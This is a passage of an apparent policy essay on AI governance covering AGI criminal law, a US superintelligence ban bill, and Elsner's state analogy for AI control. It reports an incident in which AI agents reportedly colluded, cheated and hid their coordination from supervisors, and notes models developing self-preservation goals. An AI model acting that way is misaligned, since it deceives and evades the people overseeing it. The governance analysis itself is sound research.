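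The resentment persisted in July 2026, when *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, warned that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would serve their members and leave everyone else to manage the consequences. China was meanwhile preparing its own high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, with representatives from dozens of countries.

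The EU's AI Act entered into force seven weeks before the article was published, but the article calls it a proposal that mainly regulates deployment. The final version of the Act also places duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Prison as a safeguard

Mamak (2025), in *AGI crimes?*, argued that national criminal law should also count as one of the possible tools for addressing existential risk from AGI, which is usually seen as a global problem that countries should tackle internationally first. Legislatures could create new offences, "AGI crimes", to complement other legal measures, and these offences might motivate and speed up further regulation.

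One serious difficulty is deciding whom to punish when an AI system causes harm. *'Hard AI Crime'* defines its subject as harm that an AI agent causes intentionally, in the sense that the same act would be a crime if a person did it with the required state of mind, but for which no human is criminally responsible. The designers didn't intend the harm, and the more autonomous the system is, the harder the harm was to foresee. Punishing the system also makes little sense, because it lacks legal personality and the capacities that criminal responsibility requires.

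That objection defeats a law that applies only after AGI does harm, but not a law against building or releasing a forbidden system. The first kind would be useless against extinction anyway, because no court would be left to apply it. Legislatures already punish drunk driving whether or not the driver hits anyone, and they could treat reckless AI development the same way. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the developers did and knew, instead of what the machine intended.

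When Mamak wrote, no major EU initiative and few national legal systems had adapted criminal liability to AI, according to *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*. The EU's draft AI Liability Directive dealt only with civil compensation, and the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw it. A working group of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, has gathered national replies to a questionnaire on AI and criminal liability in the *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

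A US bill announced in September 2026 goes much further. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who violate its bans, which they compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. It combines national punishment with pressure for wider regulation, much as Mamak envisaged, though nothing in the summary suggests Mamak's influence.

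The bill also exposes a problem with AGI crimes, because criminal law has to make clear in advance what is forbidden. According to the summary, "superintelligence" includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This is closer to the usual definition of AGI, and the best models of late 2026 arguably meet it already. A prosecutor and a developer could disagree in good faith about whether a crime had taken place.

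Prison may also fail to deter someone who expects to save the world or rule it, and a developer can move abroad. An international court could address the problem of developers moving. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends studying the International Criminal Court as a model, without claiming that the court is best practice. But the court tries individuals, not companies, and neither the United States nor China is a member. National law is a better place to start, at least in the few countries where the leading laboratories operate, although a government that runs its own secret AGI project is unlikely to prosecute itself.

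### States as a model for superintelligence

Much writing on superintelligence treats it as something without precedent, so that people can predict its behaviour only from first principles. Elsner (2025), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, rejected this. The argument has three main steps:

1. The best candidates for practical superintelligence are systems made up of many interacting agents.
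2. States also combine many different intelligences to achieve goals beyond any individual.
3. What political philosophers have learned about controlling states may therefore help to control such systems, or reveal flaws in existing proposals.

States have some of the problems that worry AI researchers. A government must rely on officials who know more than it does and have interests of their own, which economists call a principal-agent problem. States with very different aims also tend to seek money, territory and security, because these help with almost any aim. AI theorists call the same tendency in machines instrumental convergence. Elsner drew two remedies from political thought, liberal checks and balances and Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy. Both explain how the people who make up a state constrain what it does.

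*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals among AI agents have the same structure as the principal-agent problems economists study in organisations. It adds that adjusting training rewards has not stopped models from developing self-preservation goals, and recommends using the tools of social science.

The OpenAI incident also supports the diagnosis, but it casts doubt on the remedy. Axios reported that the agents told one another they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and that they tried to hide both their cheating and their coordination. Checks and balances work when officials have rival interests and some reason to expose each other. A thousand copies of the same model may have neither, so if power were divided among them, they could conspire instead of checking one another. Designers would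 need agents that really differ, perhaps from competing companies, and some of those agents would have to answer to people.

Those people would also have to understand what they were checking. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that citizens control power by contesting it, which requires them to recognize when an interference is arbitrary. A parliament can usually follow what a ministry has done, if slowly and with help, but it may be unable to follow a system whose reasoning is far beyond that of any of its members. This is the strongest objection to Elsner's analogy, because states are superhuman in what they can do but are made up of individuals who are only human.

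Arendt recognised a similar limit in her own account of power. In *On Violence* she argued that even tyrants depend on other people's support, but she made an exception for robot soldiers, which might let one man destroy whomever he pleased. Elsner's most persuasive point is a related one, that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of people who take part in a state's decisions. When a government replaces an official or soldier with software, there is one fewer person who can refuse an order. That warning holds even if political philosophy is of little use for aligning machines.

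### Responsibility in newer work, and the missing replies

Newer articles return to the question of who should be responsible for what. AI & Society's list of papers from June 2026 includes *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, which objects to current approaches to auditing AI and, as its title indicates, calls for standing boards to take charge of the standards. Such boards would oversee auditors, a duty that Emery-Xu and colleagues' table leaves rather vague. The same list includes *A sociotechnological-system approach to AI ethics*, which argues that discussions of autonomous systems and AI safety often overlook the human input on which algorithms depend. Ruckenstein made much the same complaint in Curmudgeon Corner. The list doesn't give section labels, so either article may be a Research article rather than an Open Forum one.

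No Open Forum author appears to have answered another directly on these subjects. The five articles of 2024 came out too close together to respond to one another, and none of the 27 Open Forum titles from that summer is marked as a reply to another article. White, Brandt and their colleagues debated doomsday in 2023, but their exchange appeared as an editorial.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared restricting one's own country without a worldwide framework to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. Mamak was more hopeful about national law, as a complement to other measures that might also speed up further regulation. The effect of one country's law depends largely on how far ahead that country is in AI. A ban in the United States would bind several of the world's leading laboratories and give Washington something to offer China in negotiations, while a ban in a country with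 no leading laboratory would change little.

Elsner's warning also counts against an international monopoly. Two governments that each held a key could stop a dangerous training run, but they could also agree to one that everybody else opposed, and nobody else could block it.
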